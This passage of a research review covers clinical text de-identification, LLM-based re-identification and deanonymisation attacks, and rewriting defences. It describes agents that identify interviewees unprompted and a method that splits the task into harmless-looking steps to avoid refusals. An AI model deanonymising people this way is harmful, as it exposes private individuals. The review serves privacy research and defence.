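Harder tests showed weaker protection. In one, four readers from inside and outside the institution that produced the notes searched 200 of them for leaked identifiers. On average they found 26.8% of the leaks, and little more than a third of the items they flagged were real leaks. A simulated attacker using software did better. The attacker had 800 released notes, marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of them, and trained a detector on those marks, expecting it to miss the same kinds of identifiers as the original detector. The attacker then treated identifiers that the new detector missed in the other half as suspected leaks. This method found 211 of the 310 real leaks, or 68%, and mistook 191 surrogates for leaks.

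Using the same surrogate for every mention of a name can also expose names the software missed. If "Tillery" appears nine times in a file and "Parnell" once, in a sentence clearly about the same patient, a reader can guess that "Parnell" is the real name. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (2025) proposes using a chain of random choices to pick the surrogate for each mention, and reports less leakage on two collections of real records. However, this makes it harder for readers to follow one person through a file. The paper leaves attacks that use copied detectors or language models for later work.

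### A hundred notes from a children's hospital

Palacios and colleagues collected 100 notes from 96 pediatric cancer patients. Three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes, of which about 72% were dates and 22% were names. The researchers compared eight language models, each given a prompt that listed the 18 HIPAA identifier categories, with two purpose-built systems: OpenMed PII, a small trained labeller, and TiDE, which Stanford uses on its own records.

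| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| TiDE | 75.9% | about 80% |
| OpenMed PII | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | about 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.9% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1, at 92%. DeepSeek V3.2 found more identifiers but made 2,264 needless removals, against 679 for Sonnet.

The comparison puts TiDE at a slight disadvantage. In normal use, TiDE also searches for a list of each patient's known details, but the researchers switched this off because the language models had no such list. On 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, which contained mostly standard identifiers, TiDE found about 97% of the identifiers with or without the list, and the best language model's lead in F1 shrank from 14 points to 3. In the cancer notes, TiDE struggled with items that need context. It found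 every medical record number, but only 47.9% of phone numbers and 15.7% of miscellaneous codes.

The average note had about 53 identifiers, so 96% recall leaves about two in each note. A single missed identifier can be enough to identify someone, so the share of notes with no misses also matters. If every identifier had the same independent 96% chance of being found, a 53-identifier note would have a 0.96⁵³ chance of coming out clean, or about 0.115, which is one note in nine. For half of such notes to be clean, recall would have to be 98.7%, and for nine in ten, 99.8%. The true share of clean notes was probably higher than one in nine, because the notes varied greatly in length and real misses cluster. A model that fails on an abbreviation once tends to fail on it throughout a note.

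Sonnet missed 211 identifiers, and 61 of them were specific to the hospital. Most were abbreviations such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, along with clinic codes and building names such as Mark Wallace Tower. Every system struggled with these, because general English gives no clue that TCH is a place. When the researchers named four types of local identifier in the prompt, with examples, Sonnet missed only 13 of the 61. Its recall rose from 95.8% to 97.5%, but its precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7%. A third prompt, with examples of text to leave alone, recovered part of the lost precision. Passing the notes through several cooperating models, in 14 arrangements, did not improve F1. The researchers wrote the extra instructions after studying errors in these same notes, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

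The models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them and confirmed that all were real identifiers, mostly local abbreviations again. The researchers then corrected the annotations in the ten notes where models and annotators disagreed most, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. On those ten notes, Sonnet's recall with the original prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, although its output had not changed. This drop overstates the problem for the whole set because the notes were chosen for their high disagreement. Still, 96% recall means that a model found 96% of the identifiers three trained people noticed, and every score measured against human annotation has the same limitation.

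### Training on local notes

A hospital can adapt software to its own notes by writing better prompts or by training a small model on those notes. Hellemans and colleagues trained a compact transformer on 4,470 annotated notes from Antwerp University Hospital and tested it on 300 others. It found 98.9% of the identifying text, measured in characters, and removed 0.24% of the non-identifying text. The two human annotators scored 98.8% and 98.5% against the final agreed annotations, which they had helped to produce.

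Qwen3-8B, a comparison language model small enough to run inside the hospital, found 84.2% of the identifiers. It took three hours and ten minutes to process the 300 notes, while the trained model took 18 seconds on the same hardware. This is compatible with the Texas results, because the models there were far larger and ran in a commercial cloud, which isn't an option for a hospital that can't send its notes outside.

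The trained model lost its advantage outside the hospital. Its recall dropped to 87.0% on the general-practice notes, below the 90.3% of a twin trained only on invented notes. The twin was also less sensitive to changes in format. Uppala likewise found that a modest amount of matching data helped a lot. XLM-RoBERTa, a general multilingual model, overtook Privacy Filter on synthetic English text after about 500 labelled examples.

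### Detection, usefulness and re-identification together

*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) measured recall, whether the text was still useful, and whether anyone could be identified, all on the same documents. Excellent recall alone doesn't establish the other two. The documents were 400 German discharge letters, the 1,268 judgments of the Text Anonymization Benchmark, about 6,000 news and other texts in English, Chinese and Arabic, and 58,636 emails from the energy company Enron. The team ran 15 detectors, from rules to large language models, and recommends replacing anything flagged by at least one of 13 of them.

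In the discharge letters, this combination missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person. It missed so few because it replaced words liberally, including about 13% of the words that were not identifiers in the letters and 38% in the emails. Even so, 9.5% of the letters still contained at least one identifier, counting every type the team meant to replace and not just names. A name remained in 47 of the 1,268 judgments.

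How useful the letters remained depended mainly on these needless replacements. The researchers ran a program that extracts drug names from the letters before and after replacement. Its score fell from 0.371 to 0.364 when they replaced only what a majority of the 15 detectors flagged, and by about 0.02 when they replaced whatever any detector flagged. The score of a second program, which sorts sections of a letter by type, fell by 0.072 from 0.749 with surrogates, and by 0.038 with category tags. Surrogates were much better for programs that look for names, because these don't recognise a tag as a name.

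To test re-identification, the researchers built a profile of the words that surround each person's name and tried to match people across documents. In the unprotected emails, this ranked the right person first among 3,697 candidates 71.98% of the time. After replacement it succeeded 0.93% of the time, or 3.94% if the attacker could train on labelled examples. Random guessing would succeed 0.03% of the time. When the researchers required two detectors to agree before replacing anything, names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the attack without labelled examples succeeded five times as often. An attack that matched common surrogates to common real names identified nobody.

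Another attack gave a language model one mention of a person and ten candidate names. In the court judgments, the model chose correctly 11% of the time with surrogates, about the rate of guessing, but 34% with category tags. The team explains the difference by suggesting that the model remembers published judgments and that a false name misleads it, while a category tag doesn't. An attacker can remove this benefit by replacing every surrogate with a tag, which gives exactly the tagged version.

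In a blog post, also called *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) advises readers to "spend on recall, not on cleverer replacement", and concludes that with enough detectors, pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe". The email results support the advice well, but the evidence for the conclusion is weaker. It comes from clinical letters that were already de-identified, into which the researchers inserted new names for the software to find. Matching patients across letters worked only 2.73% of the time even before replacement, because more than half of the patients appeared in only one letter, so a low rate after replacement is little evidence of safety. The team also left all dates unchanged and tested only attacks on names, so the results don't show whether an attacker could recognise a patient from the illness and circumstances.

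### Whose identifiers get missed

Average recall can hide large differences between people. Palacios and colleagues could not check whether their systems missed identifiers more often for some groups of patients, because the software removes the details that define those groups and the researchers had never extracted them. This common obstacle helps explain why hospitals seldom know whether this happens with their own notes.

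When Hellemans and colleagues swapped different names into notes, recall did not fall significantly for either of their models. Changing the format of the names had a larger effect, lowering the hospital-trained model's recall by 19.2 percentage points on one test set. This fits the warning on Privacy Filter's card about initials, strings of honorifics and regional naming customs. A patient whose family writes names in an unfamiliar order, or whose clinician uses only initials, may be at more risk than one with a rare surname in the usual place.

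In tests by Maier and colleagues, the full set of 13 detectors found 99.1% of mentions of people in English text, 93.2% in Chinese and 87.8% in Arabic, so it missed them about 14 times as often in Arabic as in English. For all identifier types together, it found 98.9% in English, 86.8% in Chinese and 61.4% in Arabic.

Estimates of a single model's accuracy vary widely with the test. De Bourcy and colleagues report that the recall of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on synthetic text was 93.1% in Portuguese, 89.0% in Russian, 85.6% in Arabic and 80.1% in Hausa. In a separate test with a clue before each identifier, its recall was 95.6% in English and between 71.5% and 82.1% in eleven other languages. Uppala measured an F1 of about 3% in Ukrainian and 4% in Farsi, but on general text such as encyclopedia articles, where the model's F1 was 40% even in English. OpenAI trained the model to flag private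 individuals, so it may rightly ignore many of the public figures in such articles. The low scores therefore probably overstate the gap between English and other languages, though English scored highest both on this general text and in the test with clues.

Surrogates, the names that replace real ones, can add to the inequality. Stanford's system matched them to a person's gender but not their ethnicity, according to *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* (2023). If the software misses one Vietnamese surname in a Vietnamese patient's file and replaces the other names with ones drawn from a mostly English-speaking population, the real surname will be easy to spot.

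## Can people be identified after the identifiers are removed?

A detector can find every identifier on its list and still leave enough for a reader to work out who the text is about. For instance, Safe Harbor and OpenAI's Privacy Filter both leave in Edith Parnell's age and illness. An attacker can use such details to infer facts that the text does not state, or to look for the one person who fits all of them.

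### How four details narrow to one person

Suppose a company interviews people about their work and publishes the transcripts without names, employers or places. One participant says:

> I left the navy at thirty, one of three women on my ship, and retrained as a vet. I ring church bells, so Sundays are out.

A name detector would change nothing here. But take a country of 50 million adults and some rough, invented shares:

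| Detail | Share of adults | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| works as a vet | 1 in 2,000 | 25,000 |
| served in the navy | 1 in 250 | 100 |
| is a woman | 1 in 2 | 50 |
| rings church bells | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |

The last figure is the number of people expected to fit all four details by chance. We already know the speaker fits them, and there is about a one-in-twenty chance that anyone else in the country does too. Someone who finds a woman who is a vet, rings bells and used to be in the navy can therefore be about 95% sure of having the right person.

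One detail can change the odds of another, but multiplying the shares assumes that the details are independent. If women make up only a tenth of former sailors, 10 people remain after the third row instead of 50. If vets ring bells ten times as often as other adults, because many of them live in villages, the final figure is 0.1. A fifth detail, such as mornings spent with cattle, would reduce the figure very little, because many vets work with cattle.

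Attributes such as age, sex and occupation are not independent of one another. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of chief executives, among whom a woman of 30 is easier to identify than a man of 50. The researchers therefore drew people from US census records, which keep the real combinations of these and other attributes. A language model then wrote an invented medical appointment, meeting or chatbot conversation around each person's details. The researchers ran the texts through 12 anonymisation tools and had a second language model infer what it could from the output. They counted a person as identified if the second model recovered a direct identifier, or enough quasi-identifiers to have a better than one-in-five chance of picking the right person out of the US population.

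Averaged over the anonymisation tools, the attacker identified 44% of people when the text stated their details plainly and 69% when it put them in unusual forms such as slang or odd formatting. When the text only implied the details, the attacker identified 28%, compared with 32% without anonymisation. In the plainly worded texts, the tools caught most direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from quasi-identifiers. These rates are high partly because Krčo and colleagues chose people whose details made them nearly unique. The risk would be lower for someone with a common job in a large state.

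### Inferring facts that the text does not state

An attacker may need only a few attributes to start such a search, and language models are good at inferring them from text. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic demonstration, using 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments. The profiles were labelled by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. GPT-4, the best of nine models tested, matched the label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. In one example, it inferred that a commuter lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting at a junction to make a hook turn, a manoeuvre drivers use there.

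The researchers inferred the labels from the posts themselves, so these scores measure agreement with careful human readers and don't establish where anyone really lived. The human readers had an advantage over the model because they could see which forums a person used and search the web. The model's main advantage was that it worked about 240 times faster than the people who wrote the labels, at about a hundredth of the price.

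Masking helped mainly where people had stated a fact outright. Staab and colleagues used a commercial Microsoft detector to remove places, organisations, dates, ages and other details from the comments. GPT-4 still inferred the right location 55% of the time, down from 86%. Its accuracy across attributes fell from 85.0% to 43.9% for the labels that humans had found easiest, but only from 69.2% to 61.5% for the hardest, although there were at most 23 of those.

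*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) partly answers the objection about labels by using 93,591 comments from 208 Reddit users who had declared their own age and sex, after filtering out comments that gave the answer away. Its system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, was right 84.6% of the time. A simpler method that gave the same model each user's whole history reached 92.1%, though it failed on seven users whose histories were too long. On a synthetic benchmark with eight attributes, three methods scored between 87% and 89%. The scoring was lenient, counting an age range as correct if it contained the true age. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures probably understate what a current model can do.

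The system also cites the posts behind each guess, typically about 3% of a user's history. Given only those posts, GPT-4o recovered the attribute 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts. A user could therefore reduce the risk considerably by deleting those posts, but the rest of the history would still contain clues.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models generally inferred attributes better within the Llama-2 and Qwen3 families, but Google's Gemma-4 with 12 billion parameters beat a Qwen3 model with 14 billion. Pictures can also provide clues. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested six models on invented posts that combined words and pictures, and all six outperformed human judges.

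### Heart-failure notes after de-identification

Identifying people from clinical notes is harder than from a Reddit history, because hospitals usually remove identifiers before sharing the notes. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) tested what remained in notes on heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York after de-identification with three tools: the rule-based Philter, a neural network developed for Dutch records, and ClinicalBERT, a transformer trained on clinical text.

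The attack uses two neural networks. One turns each patient's profile, with items such as birth date, sex and address, into a vector, and the other does the same for each de-identified note. The researchers trained both so that a note's vector would have a high dot product (the sum of the products of matching numbers) with its own patient's vector. To attack a new note, the system picks the patient whose vector gives the highest dot product. Because it trains on notes de-identified by the same tool, it can learn to use whatever details that tool tends to leave behind.

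Before any masking, the system matched about 90% of notes to the right patient. When ClinicalBERT masked the 5% of the text it rated most likely to identify someone, the rate fell to about 40%. With more than 20% of the text masked, the system still matched 9% of notes in a database of several thousand patients. About half of the successful matches on heavily masked notes relied on quasi-identifiers. In one case, the patient's age, sex and city were enough because nobody else in the database shared all three.

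The 9% match rate is for an attacker who has a profile of every patient and tens of thousands of other cleaned notes, which a hospital employee might have but a stranger would not. Morris and colleagues also selected, for each patient, the note that mentioned the most details from the profile. An early version of the system that took each patient's first note, and read less of it, matched only 5%. But the networks were small and had no knowledge beyond the hospital's records, so the system could not have found Parnell through a newspaper profile. The researchers suggest that a hospital use the method on its own notes before release and increase the masking until the match rate falls below a limit it sets. This is probably the method's best use, since the hospital has everything the attack requires.

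### Guessing the words behind the masks

An attacker without a patient database can try to infer the masked words from their context. If a court judgment reads "[NAME] was arrested in [PLACE] on [DATE]", the surrounding sentences may contain enough information to work out the missing details, especially for someone who has read other documents about the case.

*Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) tests whether masked text can be recovered in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights from the Text Anonymization Benchmark. For each masked span, the system finds relevant passages in a collection of background documents, and a language model proposes the missing words. The system then inserts the guess into the text to help with the next one. The order matters little by itself, but an early mistake can mislead later guesses,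 so the researchers repeated the process in several orders and chose the answer with the most support. This improved the results, as did using a model trained to reason at length before answering, although that model took about 25 times as long.

They compared two attackers. One had general background material, such as court summaries and legal reports. The other had the original judgments. These are the shares of masked spans that the strongest version recovered word for word:

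| Masked item | General material | Original judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers | 6.6% | 81.5% |
| Quasi-identifiers | 16.2% | 55.2% |
| All | 15.3% | 57.2% |

Someone who holds the original judgment does not need to guess, so the second column is a worst case. The first column also favors the attacker, because the general material included synthetic articles that another model wrote from the original judgments. Even so, the attacker rarely recovered a name. A correct date or town does not identify anyone by itself, but it restores one of the details that masking was meant to remove from the calculation about the vet. The language model had only 4 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

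### Matching two accounts of the same person

Many people have one account in their own name and another under a pseudonym. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied how often language models can connect the two. Under the No Linkage criterion in the draft European guidelines, an owner has to rule out this kind of match.

Researchers can't easily check such matches, because people who hide their identity don't confirm it. Lermen and colleagues therefore built three tests in which they already knew the answer. In the first, they took users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then tried to find each LinkedIn user among about 89,000 forum accounts. In the second, they separated 9,781 Reddit users' activity in a large film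 community from their activity in five smaller ones, then tried to match the two. In the third, they split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later parts, a year apart, and searched for 5,000 users among 10,000 candidates.

In each test, language models summarised what the posts revealed, found the most similar candidates, chose among them and rated their own confidence. The attacker could decline to guess when confidence was low. Recall is the share of people the attack matched correctly, and precision is the share of its guesses that were right. For comparison, the researchers adapted the method that linked Netflix ratings to IMDb accounts.

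| Test | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 55% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film communities | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit histories split in time | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

In the film test, users who had disclosed more were easier to find. The test used only the films that users had discussed, their opinions of them and the dates. At 90% precision, the attack found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more in both.

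Identification also gets harder as the number of candidates grows. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to about 55% with all 89,000. The researchers extrapolate to about 45% with a million, but they had no data at that scale. The people in this test had publicly linked their accounts, so they may have been less careful about what they wrote than someone who wants to stay hidden.

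A harder problem for the attacker is that most people in a search may have no match at all. In the main tests everyone did. Let π be the share of people who have a match. For those people, let TPR be the rate of correct guesses and FMR the rate of wrong ones. For people without a match, any guess is wrong, and FPIR is how often the attacker makes one. Then:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

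The precision of a re-identification attack depends on how many of the people it targets have a match to find. Suppose an attack names the right person for 50% of targets who have a match (TPR), the wrong person for 2% of them (FMR), and someone for 5% of targets who have no match (FPIR). These rates are invented. If everyone has a match, precision is 0.5/0.52, or 96%. If only one person in a hundred has a match, the same rates give a precision of 0.005/(0.005 + 0.0002 + 0.0495), or about 9%, so about ten of every eleven names the attack produces are wrong.

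An attacker can make fewer wrong guesses by guessing only when very confident. Lermen and colleagues report that their attack keeps a recall of about 9% at 90% precision even if just one person in 10,000 has a match. This estimate is weak because 90% precision under those conditions requires wrong guesses on fewer than about one in a million people without a match, and the test included only 5,000 such people. Even with no wrong guesses on those 5,000, the true error rate could be as high as about 6 in 10,000, which would put precision below 2%. The results are good evidence that an attacker can pick a person out of a known group, but much weaker evidence about mass searches of the whole internet.

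### Interviews with known subjects

The researchers also let language models search the web and work as agents that could plan and carry out several steps without help. The agent received summaries of 338 Hacker News profiles with direct identifiers removed. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile.

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) built a larger test of this kind to measure which defences work. They started with 822 people who had answered questions from the public on a Reddit forum and had linked to pages about themselves. A language model extracted facts from those pages and wrote an invented interview with each person about using AI at work. Reviewers then removed names and other details that would directly identify the speaker. When people tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones, they did no better than chance, with an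 accuracy of 49.3%.

The attackers were nine models in 15 configurations, which differed in whether the model could search the web and how much it reasoned before answering. The five best configurations, two of which used models that anyone can download, named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. For 506 of the 822 interviews, at least one configuration named the right person.

Every model tested both with and without web search did better with it. Three downloadable models still named 15% to 28% of the subjects without searching, from what they had learned in training, so a data owner can't assume that people are unidentifiable because their pages have gone offline. With search, the main difficulty was getting the subject's name to appear in the results. The best configuration did so in 53.3% of interviews, and once the name had appeared, models chose it 91.2% of the time.

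The models' confidence ratings make the attack more useful than its overall accuracy suggests. When six of the strongest configurations rated an answer highly likely, they were right between 89% and 97% of the time, so an attacker could keep only those answers and have a mostly correct list. Averaged over the configurations, these confident answers identified 51% of professors, whose publications and employers are easy to look up, but 6% of actors, who share their credits with large casts.

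Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 interviews sampled from those in which at least one of 12 configurations had identified the subject. The identification rates are therefore far higher than for the full set.

| Defence | Average accuracy of 12 attackers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar entities | 62.0% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Instructing the model to protect privacy | 21.6% |

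After masking, at least one attacker still identified the subject in 85.3% of the sample. The masking software, Presidio, changed only 0.42% of the characters because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned with a project and a time period. It would leave the same kind of clues in the interview with the vet.

Replacing true details with false ones worked better. The researchers replaced facts from each subject's list with plausible alternatives in the interview, which stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models flagged a detail that contradicted their guess, treated it as an error in the transcript and named the person anyway. The method also requires a list of the facts that identify someone, which a data owner seldom has, and it leaves false statements in the data. For example, changing a vet to a dentist would mislead a researcher studying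 how vets use AI.

The privacy instruction produced the lowest average, but it is the least dependable of the defences because an attacker running the model can leave it out. Results also varied widely between configurations. One named nobody, while another still named someone in 139 of the 143 interviews. When models withheld the name, 58% of their answers still described the subject's job, institution or other distinguishing details, and in 37% the name had already appeared in the model's search.

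Wrong answers can also do harm. When a model had the right name in its search results but gave a different answer, it named another specific person 81.6% of the time. A defence that only misleads the attacker may therefore shift the harm to a stranger.

All the subjects had put information about themselves on the public internet, so the 48% figure is not an estimate for people in general. A search engine would find little about someone with no professional page, publications or press coverage, however distinctive their interview.

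### When nobody asks for a name

Wen and Li told the models to identify the interviewees. In ordinary use, nobody gives that instruction, and a model might simply summarise the text. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents identify people anyway, using pairs of invented sources, one anonymous and one with names, that overlapped in a few details. When asked only to analyse the two sources, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 still linked the anonymous person to a name in 16 of 20 cases. When asked to identify the person, GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20. Agents may therefore identify people unprompted when the evidence is in front of them. But because each pair contained a single correct link, the test is weak evidence of how often this happens in daily use.

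Ko and colleagues also repeated two famous attacks on real data. In the first, with 1,000 Netflix users and just two slightly distorted ratings for each target, GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the original method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5. In the second, an agent with web access read 40 search histories that the internet company AOL had published without names in 2006. The researchers had picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. The agent produced 10 names that they could confirm from public sources. The original attacks required specialists, but these needed a description of the task in plain English.

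### Real interviews from Anthropic

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which a chatbot asked professionals about their use of AI. It had first removed some personal details. The interviewees included 125 scientists, whose work is unusually easy to trace because a description of a project can lead to a published paper that names its authors.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to particular publications, in some cases pointing to a single person. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists and judged that their agent had identified nine. Both Li and Lermen's group had chosen scientists who talked about specific research. The six and nine scientists are about 5% and 7% of all 125 scientists.

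Wen and Li tried to identify the interviewees in all 1,250 interviews. A first pass produced confident answers for 124, but about half of these pointed to Anthropic's own dataset instead of a person. They repeated the search up to four times and kept a name only if it came up in at least three runs, with high confidence in at least two. This left 43 matches, or 3.4%. They also ran a version that broke the task into harmless-looking steps and never mentioned identifying anyone. It found 27 of the 43, so refusing requests to name people would not have prevented most of these matches.

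The researchers informed Anthropic but did not publish the 43 names, so nobody outside the company can check them. Repeating a search guards against lucky guesses, but a model may still pick the same wrong scientist every time. The check also excludes people a model recognises in only one or two of four runs, so the true number could be lower or higher than 43.

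## Does rewriting a text protect people better than masking it?

Masking gave little protection in the interviews that Wen and Li tested because most of the identifying clues were in ordinary phrases. Rewriting can change any phrase. For example, generalising turns "a neurosurgeon in Leeds" into "a doctor in England", which is still true but fits far more people. Paraphrasing turns it into "someone who operates on brains in Leeds", which changes the words but keeps the facts. A misleading edit turns it into "a dentist in Cardiff".

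Paraphrasing alone does little to stop a reader from inferring personal details from the facts in a text. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) ran Reddit comments through a paraphrasing model. This barely reduced the number of personal details that GPT-4 could infer and made the comments much less useful.

The difficulty in generalising a phrase is deciding how vague to make it. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) uses a test to decide. After another program marks the phrases that might identify someone, a language model writes several true replacements for each, from specific to vague, then tries to guess the original from each replacement and the surrounding text. The system keeps the most specific replacement for which the model fails to guess the original. If the next sentence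 mentions a brain tumour, the model can probably guess "neurosurgeon" from "surgeon", so the system tries "doctor". On the European court judgments of the Text Anonymization Benchmark, the re-identification risk was less than one percentage point higher than when the phrases were deleted. The method doesn't protect identifying phrases that the first program misses.

### Guess, explain, rewrite

Staab and colleagues propose adversarial anonymisation, which uses a simulated attacker to find the clues in a text. The owner chooses which attributes to hide, such as age, sex and location. One language model, acting as the attacker, guesses each attribute from the text and explains which words led to the guess. Another model uses these explanations to remove or generalise the words. The attacker then reads the new version without seeing the old one. The process repeats until the attacker can't infer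 anything more or a set number of rounds has passed.

Here is an invented post:

> Night shifts are brutal since my youngest started in reception. Missed the last Metro on Tuesday and walked home over the Millennium Bridge in my scrubs.

One round might go like this:

| Clue | Attacker's guess | Rewriter's change |
|---|---|---|
| "the last Metro", "the Millennium Bridge" | lives in Newcastle or Gateshead | "the last train", no bridge |
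| "my youngest started in reception" | lives in England or Wales, has two or more children, probably aged 30 to 45 | "with young children" |
| "night shifts", "scrubs" | nurse or other hospital worker | "work clothes" |

> Night shifts are brutal with young children. Missed the last train on Tuesday and walked home in my work clothes.

In the next round, the attacker could still guess the author's rough age from the children and a few likely jobs from the night shifts. Another rewrite might leave only "Working late is brutal with a family." That keeps the complaint, but a researcher studying hospital staff would no longer find the text.

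Staab and colleagues tested the method on the posts of 426 real Reddit users, with human labels for eight attributes. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the labels correctly from the original posts and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked them. When GPT-4 filled both roles in the loop, it guessed 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. A GPT-4 rewriter protected the posts less after five rounds without the explanations than after two rounds with them.

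In a study with 50 participants, raters also considered 93% of the rewritten texts a usable replacement for the original in an online conversation, compared with 37% of the masked ones. However, the texts lost some meaning with each round of rewriting. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters' score for preserved meaning was 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three.

The remaining 41.6% overstates what the rewritten posts reveal. After three rounds, GPT-4 guessed the author's city correctly 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after masking, but it still guessed the country correctly 46.1% of the time. A country narrows the search much less than a city. Some correct guesses also rely on stereotypes. If someone writes about shades of lipstick, the attacker guesses that the author is a woman even after the rewriter has removed every mention of her sex.

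### Steering the guess to a wrong answer

*IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop but adds false clues. The text's author, or the software, picks a wrong value for the attribute, such as an age of 45 for someone who is 30. The rewriter changes the text so that it seems to come from a 45-year-old, and stops as soon as the simulated attacker guesses wrong. In the post above, it might change the scrubs to a chef's apron.

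On 525 synthetic conversations, this reduced the attacker's accuracy from 71.2% to 7.2%, while adversarial anonymisation with the same small model, Phi-3-small, reduced it only to 43.2%. On 196 real posts, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 12.8%, against 40.8% for adversarial anonymisation. Most of the improvement came from the false value. On the synthetic conversations, stopping early reduced accuracy from 43.2% to 36.0%, adding a false value as the target reduced it to 9.5%, and also telling the rewriter the true value reduced it to 7.2%.

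The 7.2% is probably too optimistic, because Phi-3-small rewrote the texts, judged when they were safe and then attacked them. When other models did the rewriting, Phi-3-small guessed correctly between 13.5% and 15.4% of the time. The comparison also understates how well adversarial anonymisation can work, since it had reached 26% on the same conversations with GPT-4 as the rewriter. But false clues still have an advantage against a stronger attacker. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 to attack texts that a small Llama model had rewritten. DeepSeek-V3.2 inferred 12.3% of attributes after IncogniText and 19.5% after adversarial anonymisation, compared with 44.4% from the original text.

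IncogniText's rewrites are less accurate, however. Only 34.7% of them in that test were free of unfounded new information, compared with 94.2% for adversarial anonymisation. Frikha and colleagues reply that the person who wrote the text wants these changes. That is a good answer for someone who posts under a pseudonym and chooses which false details to give, but not for a hospital that shares its notes with researchers. Staab and colleagues themselves suggest that masking may suit patient records and legal documents better, since the owner can be sure that only the masked parts have changed.

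False values can also give away the true one if an author posts often. Suppose there are five age bands and the software picks one of the four wrong bands at random for each post. The true band then never appears. After ten posts, the chance that all four wrong bands have appeared is

1 − 4(3/4)¹⁰ + 6(1/2)¹⁰ − 4(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.78

so an attacker who collects the posts can often work out the author's age band by elimination. Frikha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest sometimes choosing the true value too, which they leave for future work. Keeping the same false value in every post would also avoid it.

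### Keeping what the recipient needs

The usefulness scores so far measure whether a text reads well and resembles the original, but a recipient usually needs the text for a specific task. *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) presents RUPTA, which takes that task into account. One model acts as the attacker and lists its K best guesses about the protected information. The text's privacy score is the position of the right answer on that list, or the maximum, K + 1, if the answer isn't there. A second model rates how well the text still supports the task, such as working out the person's occupation, and a third rewrites the text.

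Privacy comes first. With *p* for the privacy score and *u* for the usefulness score, version *a* is better than version *b* if

*p*(*a*) > *p*(*b*), or *p*(*a*) = *p*(*b*) and *u*(*a*) > *u*(*b*).

The rewriter therefore works only on privacy until the score reaches its maximum, then tries to restore useful detail without lowering the score. A larger K makes the test stricter because the right answer must be absent from a longer list.

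Yang and colleagues tested RUPTA on celebrity biographies and Reddit conversations. GPT-4 did the rewriting in the last three rows. They also trained a classifier on the original texts to predict the person's occupation, then ran it on the protected texts.

| Method | Biographies: attacker succeeds | Biographies: occupation correct | Reddit: attacker succeeds | Reddit: occupation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
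| Original text | 100% | 99.6% | 49.8% | 58.5% |
| Microsoft masking tool | 78.2% | 92.5% | 45.9% | 57.0% |
| IncogniText | 58.1% | 88.3% | 37.6% | 13.5% |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 52.9% | 92.0% | 35.4% | 21.3% |
| RUPTA | 52.7% | 96.0% | 35.8% | 35.8% |

RUPTA protected people about as well as adversarial anonymisation and preserved more information about occupation. The gain was larger on Reddit, where occupation is usually implied, but even there the classifier lost more than a third of its accuracy. The method requires the text's owner to know what the recipient will do with it. A hospital that protects its notes for a study of occupations may remove details that a later study of family life needs.

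About half of the celebrities remained identifiable even after the best rewriting, probably because GPT-4's training data included their life stories. IncogniText did much worse here than in its own tests, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the attacking models, the texts and the attributes to hide all differed.

### Rare phrases that lead back to the original

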